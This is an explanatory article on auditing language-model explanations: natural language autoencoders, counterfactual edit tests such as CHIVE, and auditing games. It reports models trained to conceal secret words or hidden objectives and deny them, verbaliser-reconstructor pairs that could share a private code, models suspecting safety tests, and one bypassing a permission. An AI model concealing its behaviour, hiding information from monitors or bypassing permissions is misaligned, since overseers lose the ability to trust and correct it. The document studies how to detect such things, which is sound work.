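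The bank's auditor can avoid most of this uncertainty, because they can check how a postcode affects a loan decision. If the bank trains its model to report the effects of income and savings, the auditor can ask the model about postcodes, which the training left out, and compare its answers with how its decisions change when the postcodes are edited. This would give an error rate for the model's reports about postcodes, but not for its reports about influences that nobody knows how to edit.

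## Checking explanations of activations by reconstruction

An auditor who does not know which influences to ask about can look for them in the model's activations, which may contain information that never appears in its answers or self-reports. Any description of those activations must then be checked too. In May 2026 Anthropic proposed judging a description by whether a second model can use it to reconstruct the activation, a test that does not depend on anyone finding the description convincing.

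### From numbers to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, call the tool a natural language autoencoder (NLA). An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input and then restore it. Here the compressed form is a few short paragraphs of English. The method uses three copies of one language model:

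1. The target model reads a text, and the researchers record its activation at one token, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers.
2. The verbaliser receives this activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it.
3. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces a new activation.

Training tries to make the error as small as possible:

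error = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one, and ‖h − ĥ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. The reconstructor learns to bring ĥ closer to h. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors.

The researchers report the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where h̄ is the average activation:

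FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

An FVE of 1 is a perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than producing the average activation every time.

A verbaliser that has not been trained on activations writes nonsense, so it needs starting examples. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 many passages and asked what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbaliser learned to write these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the guesses. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and training on reconstruction then raised it to 0.6 to 0.8. Claude had only the passages, so its guesses were plausible explanations that nobody had tested for faithfulness.

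### What a good reconstruction certifies

The reconstructor's only input is the description, so a high FVE is strong evidence that the descriptions carry information about the activations. As with the scores for single features, comparing the reconstructions with recorded activations removes part of the circularity. But the verbaliser and the reconstructor are trained together, so words in the descriptions could take on meanings that no outside reader would understand.

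Suppose that the activations in a bank's loan model consist of two numbers. The first measures how strongly the model represents the applicant's income, and the second does the same for the postcode. A verbaliser and a reconstructor have developed a private code:

| What the application mentions | Activation | Description | Rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income only | (4, 0) | "It mentions a postcode but no income." | (4, 0) |
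| Postcode only | (0, 4) | "It mentions income but no postcode." | (0, 4) |
| Both | (2, 2) | "It mentions neither." | (2, 2) |

Every rebuilt activation is exact, so the FVE is 1, but every description is false. Another pair might describe all three applications truthfully but rebuild the first two activations as (3, 0) and (0, 3). Its average error would be 2/3, compared with 16/3 for always producing the average activation (2, 2), so its FVE would be 0.875. Training on reconstruction alone would favour the pair with the false descriptions.

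Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves the general result. Let σ be any one-to-one rule for exchanging texts, such as swapping "income" and "postcode" wherever they occur. If the verbaliser applies the rule to everything it writes and the reconstructor reverses it before reading, the two steps cancel:

(reconstructor ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ verbaliser) = reconstructor ∘ verbaliser

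The symbol ∘ means that the step on its right happens first. Since the round trip is unchanged, every score based on it is also unchanged. A reconstruction score, however high, therefore cannot certify that the descriptions are true in their ordinary meaning.

The proof does not show that real NLAs develop such codes. Starting from Claude's English guesses and penalising the verbaliser for drifting too far in training both make a code less likely. However, in some early runs without those guesses, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw the descriptions degenerate into garbled text while the FVE rose. They think enough training would probably lead to a hidden code, although they have not seen this in NLAs that started from the guesses.

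### Checking what the words mean

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French, then passing them to the reconstructor. If the information had been hidden in odd word choices or the order of the points, the FVE should have fallen sharply. It fell only slightly, and the gap did not widen during training. Cutting the descriptions to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but that also removes ordinary content.

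This is good evidence against a code in the wording, but it would not rule out the code in the loan example. "It mentions a postcode but no income" is still false when translated into French, and a reconstructor that can process French could rebuild the same activation from it.

A code of that kind would show up as false statements, which researchers can detect when the statements are about the text the target model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations into separate claims and check each against the text. The text supported 64% of the claims about general themes, 28% of those about named people or things, and 24% of those about specific details. Most of the unsupported claims were still related to the text. For instance, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a real chronicle that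 the passage did not mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training, even as reconstruction improved.

Claims about the model's own reasoning are harder to check, because there is no text to compare them with. On average, deleting a true claim from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to certify individual claims. True claims were also more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, so the researchers read descriptions for recurring themes and look for independent evidence. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions had referred to Russian well before the answer began. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which a foreign prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still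 in the original language.

Editing a description tests its meaning more directly. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse and also changed related words such as "carrots". They passed both versions to the reconstructor and added the difference between the two rebuilt activations to Claude's own activation. When the change was strong enough, Claude stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The researchers consider the intervention successful only about half the time, partly because some endings were garbled.

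The edit may simply have made Claude more likely to write the word "mouse". Another experiment avoids this problem. Claude had to give an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and it almost always gave an even one. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the description and changed the activation to match. Claude then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than that of a random change to the activation. Because the edit did not mention odd numbers, this result is better evidence that the description captured how Claude represented the reward. However, Claude's original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

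An edit of this kind could expose the code in the loan example. Changing "income but no postcode" to "a postcode but no income" should make the model respond as if it had read a postcode, but the edit would instead move the activation towards income. The result would certify only the words that the auditor edited.

For some claims, researchers can check only whether the descriptions change in the expected direction. Descriptions sometimes suggested that Claude suspected a safety test when its answer did not mention this. Nobody can observe the suspicion itself, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to make it less likely by rewriting the prompts of eleven tests to look more realistic. Signs of suspicion in the descriptions became less common or stayed the same in every test, though several of the differences could be due to chance. They conclude that the frequency of these signs can be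 used to compare situations but does not show how strongly Claude suspects a test. In a test involving blackmail, the descriptions showed suspicion less often than Claude's own statements did, because the researchers had described only 50 tokens of each long response.

### Starting from false descriptions

The choice of starting descriptions has a lasting effect. In an experiment Denamganaï cites, researchers trained two NLAs for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. One started from Claude's best guesses and the other from descriptions Claude had deliberately made false. A judge model assessed the claims each NLA made before and after training on reconstruction.

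| Starting descriptions | Final FVE | Claims judged true before | Claims judged true after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs reconstructed activations almost equally well, although one made true claims about ten times as often as the other. Training on reconstruction also lowered the share of true claims in the NLA that started from good guesses. The other NLA did convey some true information, because its starting descriptions nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word may have greatly helped the reconstructor.

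The low percentages come from a small model and a small training set, so they may not apply to larger NLAs. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 made true claims far more often, yet its FVE was only 0.61. Different judge models assessed the two NLAs, but the comparison gives no reason to use FVE instead of checking claims.

### Telling a true account from a near miss

Descriptions with many false details might still help a reader choose between competing explanations. Denamganaï tested this on 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and 93 with Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote short, true accounts of aspects such as the topic or the user's request. It then changed one or two details to produce up to eight false versions of each account. In one case, a story about "reality-shifting" became one about time travel. A judge model read the NLA's description and picked the account that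 the description best supported.

The score is the share of false accounts that rank below the true one, so guessing gives 0.5. As a control for clues in the accounts themselves, Denamganaï repeated each test with the description of a different conversation and called the result the floor. The measure of success is how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score the right description covers:

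gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

For Qwen, the score was 0.615 and the floor 0.563, so the gain was 0.052 / 0.437, or 12%.

| What the judge model read | Gain on near misses |
|---|---|
| NLA description, Qwen | 12% |
| NLA description, Gemma | 26% |
| Transcript of the conversation, Qwen | 99.7% |

The near-perfect result for the transcript is partly due to Denamganaï's use of a model that read the same transcripts to filter out unsuitable false accounts. Even so, the descriptions left out most of what a reader would need. They were much better at identifying the conversation, and the judge model's score with Qwen's descriptions rose to 0.857 when the false accounts came from other conversations. An auditor could therefore use such a description to learn that the loan model was processing an applicant's finances, but should not expect it to show whether income or savings mattered.

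Denamganaï also tested whether a private code explained the results. In this version, a reconstructor converted the description and each account into activations and measured how similar they were. If a verbaliser and its reconstructor shared a code, that reconstructor should have done better than one from a different NLA, but Qwen's did not. Gemma's reconstructor had a gain 12 percentage points higher than Qwen's when the true account kept its original wording, but it did worse when the account was paraphrased. Gemma's pair may therefore share some conventions that other reconstructors miss, but this cannot explain why both NLAs did poorly on near misses.

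A further test of the model's reasons compared answers with and without a hint, as Zaman and Srivastava's study did. A simple statistical classifier could often detect from the activation just before the answer whether the hint had caused the answer. On two sets of questions, its AUROC was 0.73 and 0.72 for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma. Yet none of the 465 descriptions of Qwen's activations at that point, or the 630 of Gemma's, mentioned a hint.

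Denamganaï read the descriptions at only one token, so descriptions at other tokens might have mentioned the hint. But the result shows that a description can omit a cause even when the activation contains information about it.

### Describing the text instead of the model

Even a true description may reveal nothing about the target model beyond the text it was processing, which the auditor already has. According to the text-inversion objection, a verbaliser could recover that text from the activation and then comment on it as any reader would.

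Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this objection on two other tools, Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT). Both pass a target model's activations to a second model, which answers questions about them, and neither trains on reconstruction. In a typical question from a popular benchmark, the target model reads about the United States and the second model must name the country's currency. They compared the tools with the same language model given only the text and the question.

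| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

The figures are average accuracies over six kinds of question. A good score on this benchmark is therefore no evidence that a tool has found anything in the activations beyond the text. Li and colleagues also trained a model to recover the text from the activations, then had Llama answer from the recovered text alone. Llama was right on 82% of the currency questions, against 79% for LIT. A tool can therefore answer such questions by recovering the text, though these results do not prove that LIT does so.

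The second model may also answer from its own knowledge. Li and colleagues trained a target model on biographies of invented people with made-up countries, foods and games. The tools, which had not learned these facts, got every question about them wrong. They may have failed partly because the facts were hard to find in the activations. In a related test with at most ten possible answers per question, a simple classifier was right only 18% to 38% of the time.

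In a more telling reverse experiment, Li and colleagues trained the second model on the biographies and took activations from a target model that had never been trained on them. The tools answered 12% to 50% of the questions correctly, depending on the tool and the kind of question. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, but none could have come from the target model. An auditor who relied on them would have wrongly concluded that the target model contained this information.

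An NLA cannot copy a long text in full, because its descriptions are under 500 tokens and it trains on activations from longer texts. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions sometimes quote the text. The verbaliser also starts as a copy of the target model, so it may contain the same information. To rule out the text and the verbaliser as sources of a description, researchers need a target model with information found in neither.

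### Words that a model conceals

In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used three fine-tuned copies of each of four language models with publicly available NLAs. The copies had been trained to hint at "moon", "ship" or "snow" without ever saying the word. The verbalisers had been trained only on the original models, so their training gave them no information about which word a copy was concealing.

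The researchers gave every copy the same four prompts, which asked for the secret without using any of the three words. They generated a description at every token and counted how many descriptions named the copy's own secret word or one of the other two.

| Original model | Own word, whole conversation | Other words, whole conversation | Own word, identical text only | Other words, identical text only |
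|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.8% | 1.9% | 12.2% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.8% | 0.2% | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.8% | 0.02% | 25.3% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.3% | 0.2% | 13.5% | 0.3% |

Over the whole conversation, the descriptions named the right word at 14% to 27% of tokens. These figures include the copies' replies, which contained hints that a verbaliser could have picked up from the text. The last two columns leave out the replies and cover only the text that was identical for all three copies of a model. There, the descriptions named the right word at 12% to 25% of tokens and either of the other two words at no more than 2.8%. Neither text inversion nor the verbaliser's own knowledge can explain this difference, because the text was the same for each model's three copies and they shared one verbaliser. The descriptions must have drawn on something that fine-tuning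 had changed in the activations.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, isolated that change by subtracting the original model's activation from the fine-tuned copy's at the same token. The verbaliser then described the difference. With 20 secret words for each of the same four models, these descriptions revealed the word for most of the copies. The most informative tokens were in the standard text that opens every conversation, before the user or the model had written anything.

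The verbalisers had never trained on differences between activations, so Blasi Núñez and colleagues first tested whether they could describe combinations of word activations such as "king − man + woman", where the expected answer is "queen". When the researchers took the activations at the words themselves, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the expected word, and almost none mentioned the subtracted word.

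These tests show that a description can name a concept that fine-tuning added to a model's activations, but not that the rest of the description is true. At one token of a prompt asking for the secret word, Torrielli and colleagues' description for the "ship" copy of Gemma-3-12B mentioned an educational word puzzle and a clue about the "smallest unit of transportation", though the prompt contained no such clue. The researchers knew which three words to count, but an auditor who didn't know the secret would have to notice that "ship" kept recurring among the invented details, then find another way to test whether it was the secret.

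## Replacing judgements with measured outcomes and planted answers

Torrielli and colleagues knew which word each model was concealing, so they could count the descriptions that named it. The bank's auditor has no planted answers, but can run the loan model on an edited application and record the decision. Planted answers and measured outcomes can both be used to check explanations without relying on a rater or a self-report.

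### Predicting other answers from an explanation

An explanation has counterfactual simulatability if it helps someone predict what the model will do on changed inputs. Researchers had long applied this standard to other kinds of explanation, and *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied it to explanations in ordinary sentences. In the paper's example, a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it doesn't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

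GPT-4 once answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca, because Morocco is a Muslim country where pork is uncommon. Although this explanation is right about Morocco, it would lead readers to expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, and GPT-4 answered that it is not.

For each explanation, Chen and colleagues had a language model write related questions. People, or GPT-4 on one of the two datasets, worked out which answer the explanation implied, if any. The researchers then put the questions to the model and calculated:

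precision = questions where the model gave the implied answer / questions where the explanation implied an answer

On yes-or-no questions about facts, the explanations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had an average precision of about 80%. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the measure does respond to bad explanations. People's plausibility ratings were almost unrelated to precision, with a rank correlation of 0.02, although different people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.38.

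Explanations may contribute little to a precision of 80%, because someone could have guessed many of the answers without reading them. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has a predictor guess the model's answer first without the explanation and then with it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) does the same with people and judge models. If a predictor is right 74% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the explanation has added six percentage points.

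### CHIVE

Most tests of this kind used causes that researchers had put into the prompt, such as a hint. In August 2026, *Would this change your answer?* presented CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated procedure for behaviour that nobody had planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) developed it at Anthropic and its fellowship programme. Most of the prompts come from real conversations between people and chatbots.

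One of their cases concerns a function in a computer program, randomNum(max, min). It multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second number. With the numbers 10 and 2, it returns values from 2 to 11, but the model Gemma-3-27B usually described the range as 2 to 9. CHIVE works in four steps:

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times.
2. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour, which then stays fixed.
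3. The investigator runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt and collects 30 new answers, and another model applies the fixed question to every answer.
4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

For the function, the experiments gave roughly these results:

| Edit to the prompt | Answers with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
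| Rename max and min to a and b | 3% |
| Rename only max | 17% |
| Rename only min | 7% |
| Rename them to upper and lower | 57% |
| Add a comment on what the two numbers do | 73% |
| Remove the surrounding code | 93% |

The investigator concluded that the two names together suggest a range and that Gemma follows the names rather than the arithmetic. An investigator who had renamed only "max" would have seen the error nearly vanish and might have blamed that word alone.

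Measured outcomes can also contradict a model's stated reasons. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and cited the show's popularity in its reasoning. When the investigator moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in 4 of 30 answers.

Karvonen and colleagues base their answer key on the experiments rather than on the investigator's explanations. They find many of the explanations compelling but expect some to be partly wrong or to miss important causes. They turn the experiments into claims that a particular edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard results in between. The false claims are hard to dismiss on sight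 because each concerns an edit that the investigator thought worth testing.

Further filters removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and effects that did not recur when an agent repeated the edit. For Gemma, this left 1,294 of 4,433 claims. The main results were the same without the filters.

### Tools that read activations did not help

Karvonen and colleagues used the claims to test a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a sparse autoencoder and an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also query one of these tools. It could not run the edit, since that would have given it the answer.

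The table shows the AUROC for Gemma, where 0.5 is chance, together with the results for two other predictors.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result with a second model under study, with more queries per claim, and after repeated attempts to improve how the predictor used the tools.

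The tools did affect Claude's answers. With the NLA, its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that did not. The descriptions mostly made Claude more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect.

In one conversation, a user asked about streamers' goals without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. xQc is a famous streamer, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so Claude wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, Claude had leaned towards the right answer.

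The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but the conversation already showed both. A judge model found an explicit statement that this part of the prompt had caused the behaviour for only 3 of 479 true claims.

Karvonen and colleagues caution that anyone who can run the model can also run the edit, so nobody needs a tool to answer these questions. Anthropic uses such tools where no clean experiment exists, for instance to find out whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. They also note that most of the behaviours in CHIVE are simple, such as coding mistakes, and that a model might represent more sophisticated behaviour more clearly.

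They add that Anthropic's published assessments often make claims about what a model believed, for example that it thought bypassing a permission was legitimate. That claim is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permission had it believed otherwise, which is a prediction about a changed input. They conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive until an experiment supports them. That seems right, and it also applies to an auditor who reads "postcode" in a description of the loan model's activations.

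Others defend the tools as a source of hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues took four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained with the help of NLAs, including Claude's Russian reply to an English message, and described each to two older Claude models without giving the cause. Each model named the published cause among its first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The test was small, and the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, but it suggests that choosing between hypotheses is often harder than generating them.

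### Training models on measured outcomes

The same experiments can supply training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B on about 37,000 and 40,000 claims, respectively, about their own behaviour. Each model saw one of its own conversations and answered yes or no to a claim about an edit. The researchers then tested the models on hints, which the training had not targeted.

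| Model and type of hint | Said the hint mattered when it did | Said the hint mattered when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 82% (before training, 100%) | 9% (before training, 100%) |
| Qwen3-8B, cue in a multiple-choice question | 83% (99%) | 53% (99%) |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 11% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Qwen3.5-397B, cue in a multiple-choice question | 45% (19%) | 1% (1%) |

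Both models improved after training. The likelihood ratio of a "yes" from Qwen3-8B about a user's opinion rose from 1 to about 9, but for multiple-choice cues it was only 1.6. A "yes" from the larger model was strong evidence, but the model still missed most of the hints that had mattered, so its "no" was weak evidence.

The trained models also improved on new behaviours, including some from automated safety tests unlike the training conversations. On these, they predicted about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did by reading the same conversations. A different model trained on the same records did equally well, so Karvonen and colleagues found no evidence of privileged access. They note that Belinda Li and colleagues had found such evidence in the narrower setting of hints.

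Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

### Measuring the effect of a postcode

The auditor can apply the procedure to a single rejected applicant. Explanation A predicts that a higher income would make rejection much less likely, and explanation B predicts the same for a different postcode. The auditor writes down both predictions before running anything. Because a model can give different answers to the same input, the auditor runs each version of the application 30 times. The results here are invented:

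| Version of the application | Rejections | Fall in the rejection rate | 95% confidence interval for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27 of 30 | | |
| Higher income | 25 of 30 | 7 points | −12 to 25 points |
| Different postcode | 9 of 30 | 60 points | 36 to 75 points |

The postcode clearly matters for this applicant, although its effect could be much smaller than 60 points. Under CHIVE's thresholds, the claim about income would be false because the change is below 15 points. But the interval includes effects of up to 25 points. Narrowing it to about 8 points on either side would take roughly 140 runs of each version.

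Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formula for such intervals typically produces error bars that are much too small when an evaluation has fewer than a few hundred data points. If the model rejected an application 30 times out of 30, the formula would give a margin of error of zero. The table instead uses Wilson's method, which would put the true rejection rate in that case between 89% and 100%.

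Thirty runs on one application show what affected that applicant. To certify B as a general explanation, the auditor has to edit many applications. In the original example, changing the postcode altered 40% of decisions and changing the income altered 2%. With 200 applications, the intervals would be about 33% to 47% and 1% to 5%. The income edit is also a control, because if many decisions changed at random between runs, more than 2% would have changed after that edit.

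Real effects can be much smaller. A difference of 3.7 percentage points, like the one Arcuschin and colleagues found for religion, amounts to about one answer in 30. They detected it by comparing 2,500 pairs of applications and counting only the pairs that received different decisions. If b pairs changed in one direction and c in the other, McNemar's test asks how surprising the imbalance is:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

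In an invented case, 220 of 2,500 applications are approved only in the first version and 130 only in the second. The net difference is 90 applications, or 3.6 points, and z is 90 / √350, or 4.8. Chance alone would produce a z above 2 or below −2 only about 5% of the time. An auditor who tests many attributes needs a stricter threshold, as the dead salmon study illustrated. Arcuschin and colleagues divided the 5% by the number of attributes they tested.

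The edits also need checking. A judge model rejected 42% of the attributes in Arcuschin and colleagues' study because the edited texts differed in other ways. Even a postcode is hard to change on its own, because if the new one does not match the town in the address, the model may be reacting to the mismatch. The auditor could avoid this by using two postcodes from the same town.

### Building networks with known contents

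When researchers cannot find out how a model works, they can build one whose workings they already know. *Tracr* (2023) is a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer. Whoever wrote the program knows what the network computes and can check an explanation against it. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) collects 121 such programs with their networks. InterpBench, another early collection, contains networks trained to follow known programs, like the 84 that Khan and colleagues used to test AI agents.

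Compiled networks are unrealistic, and *Tracr* acknowledges that researchers will probably never compile a full language model this way. Because a compiled network's mechanism is small and tidy, failing to explain it is strong evidence against a method, but a method that succeeds may still fail on a trained model, whose mechanism nobody designed.

Researchers can also plant the answer in artificial activations. Korznikov and colleagues created 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100-dimensional space, and built every activation by adding up about 20 of them. They trained four types of sparse autoencoder on the activations and counted a feature as recovered if the autoencoder had learned a direction whose cosine similarity to it was above 0.8.

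| Type of autoencoder | Features recovered when some are much rarer than others |
|---|---|
| TopK | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | 7–9% |

All four types explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, so that score did not show the difference. They recovered mainly the most common features, partly because the rarest appeared only about once in 300,000 activations. But in an easier version where all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three recovered almost none and still explained about two-thirds of the variation.

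Without the planted features, nobody could have told from the reconstructions which autoencoder had found the right directions. The test relies on real activations also being sums of a few separate directions. If they are not, recovering the planted features is weak evidence of what an autoencoder finds in a language model.

### Hiding a behaviour for others to find

A more realistic test uses a working language model with a planted behaviour. In the loan study, Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed Gemma-3-27B to favour or penalise certain applicants. In half of the 80 cases they told it to hide the bias from its written reasoning, and in the other half they told it to state the bias. Their procedure should report only the hidden biases. It reported 34 of the 40 hidden biases and none of the 40 stated ones.

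The six misses occurred because the judge model mistook ordinary financial reasoning for an admission of the bias. All 80 cases contained a bias, so they do not show how often the procedure would report a bias where there is none.

In an auditing game, investigators look for a behaviour without knowing what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model trained to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective. But people who have seen the answer cannot audit the same model again, so researchers need a new team or a new model each time.

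Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an AI agent and built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours. One model flatters every user, another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another praises the work of Anthropic's researchers but treats everyone else normally. The models also learned not to admit to these behaviours. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses. A judge model counted the attempt as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour.

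With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had another model write many openings for texts, which the model under study then continued outside the usual format of a chat. Five tools that read or altered activations were less useful, and their effect depended on how the researchers had trained the models:

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned to conceal it | Average effect of the activation tools on success |
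|---|---|---|
| Documents describing the behaviour | Imitating answers that reveal nothing | +6.7 points |
| Conversations showing the behaviour | Imitating answers that reveal nothing | About 0 |
| Documents describing the behaviour | Also learning to avoid confessions | −3.5 points |
| Conversations showing the behaviour | Also learning to avoid confessions | −3.8 points |

A developer who tested these tools only on the first kind of model would have concluded that they help.

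The agent sometimes reached the wrong answer despite having good evidence. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The agent received summaries that described this directly, but it mistook the behaviour for sycophancy.

### Planted causes can be too easy to find

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found a reason planted behaviours may be unusually easy to detect. They compared models before and after training on a single narrow subject, using text unrelated to that subject. The average difference in activations over the first five tokens was often enough to reveal the subject. For instance, a model trained on false facts about baking showed traces of cookery while processing random web pages. An agent given these differences identified the general purpose of the training more than twice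 as well as agents that could only chat with the models.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters when the behaviour stays the same. They trained small models to believe false facts about cakes, prefer Italian food or bring up submarines in military conversations. They adjusted the training so that different versions of a model showed the behaviour about equally often. An investigator model then tried to identify the behaviour using an activation oracle.

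| How the model acquired the behaviour | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Changes to the data in a stage of the model's original training | 10.8% |
| Learning from the outputs of another model with the behaviour, average | 16.3% |

The second row is the closest to how an unwanted behaviour might arise in practice and the hardest case for the oracle. All the models are small and the behaviours harmless, so the percentages may not apply to larger models. But a success rate from one training method does not carry over to another. Mixing unrelated text into the training data did not reliably make the behaviour harder to find, although Minder and colleagues had found that such mixing removed most of the traces.

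CHIVE suggests that planted behaviours also differ from natural ones in how easily an investigator can spot their cause. All three of its tools had helped in earlier auditing games. Karvonen and colleagues point out that fine-tuning often leaves a concept in the activations that is out of place in the conversation, such as "ship" when nobody has mentioned ships, so an investigator only has to notice the odd word. When Gemma misread the random-number function, however, the cause was two names that were already in the prompt. A description that mentions those names does not show that they caused the error.

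The auditor could still use a planted answer to check the audit procedure. If the bank trained a copy of its loan model to penalise a certain postcode and the procedure missed it, nobody should trust that procedure to clear the real model. If the procedure found the planted rule, the certificate should state how the bank trained it in, because the real model might have acquired a similar preference in a way that is much harder to detect.

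### Where judgement still enters

People or models still choose which edits to try, and an experiment cannot reveal a cause that nobody thought to test. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their procedure, in which a language model proposes the attributes. An auditor can reduce the problem by asking people who know the lending business for suggestions, and by listing every attempted edit in the certificate.

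Someone also has to define the behaviour. In the random-number case, CHIVE's fixed question counts an answer as free of the error if it gives the correct range or no range at all. An edit that only made Gemma stop mentioning a range would therefore have counted as removing the error. Fixing the question in advance prevents the investigator from changing the definition to suit the results, but does not guarantee a good definition.

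Someone has to decide whether a guess matches the planted answer in the key. An agent in AuditBench gets ten guesses per attempt, which gives it more chances to say something close enough. Running the agent on an unmodified model and counting how often its guesses match the same key would show how much of its success is luck. The key may also be incomplete. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the original model's own quirks, so an agent could find a real problem and get no credit. Karvonen and colleagues tried scoring full explanations directly with a judge model, but found it unreliable because explanations often came close to the relevant experiment without matching it.

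These are mostly questions about what a text means, which other readers can check. None of them requires a rater to know why the model behaved as it did.

### Right predictions from a wrong mechanism

An explanation can predict a model's behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about how the model works. Claude said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, but it used a different procedure. The explanation still predicts Claude's answer, 95, and would predict its answer to every other sum that Claude gets right. Measured outcomes therefore certify claims about what changes the behaviour, but a claim about what happens inside the model needs an experiment inside the model.

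In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) asked two models to judge who was at fault in stories about moral conflicts, with and without a suggestion that the story's author was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5%, and the researchers found that the model explicitly acknowledged the suggestion in 113 of 500 responses. Gemma-4-E4B's accuracy fell less, from 76.2% to 72.6%, and they found only four acknowledgements.

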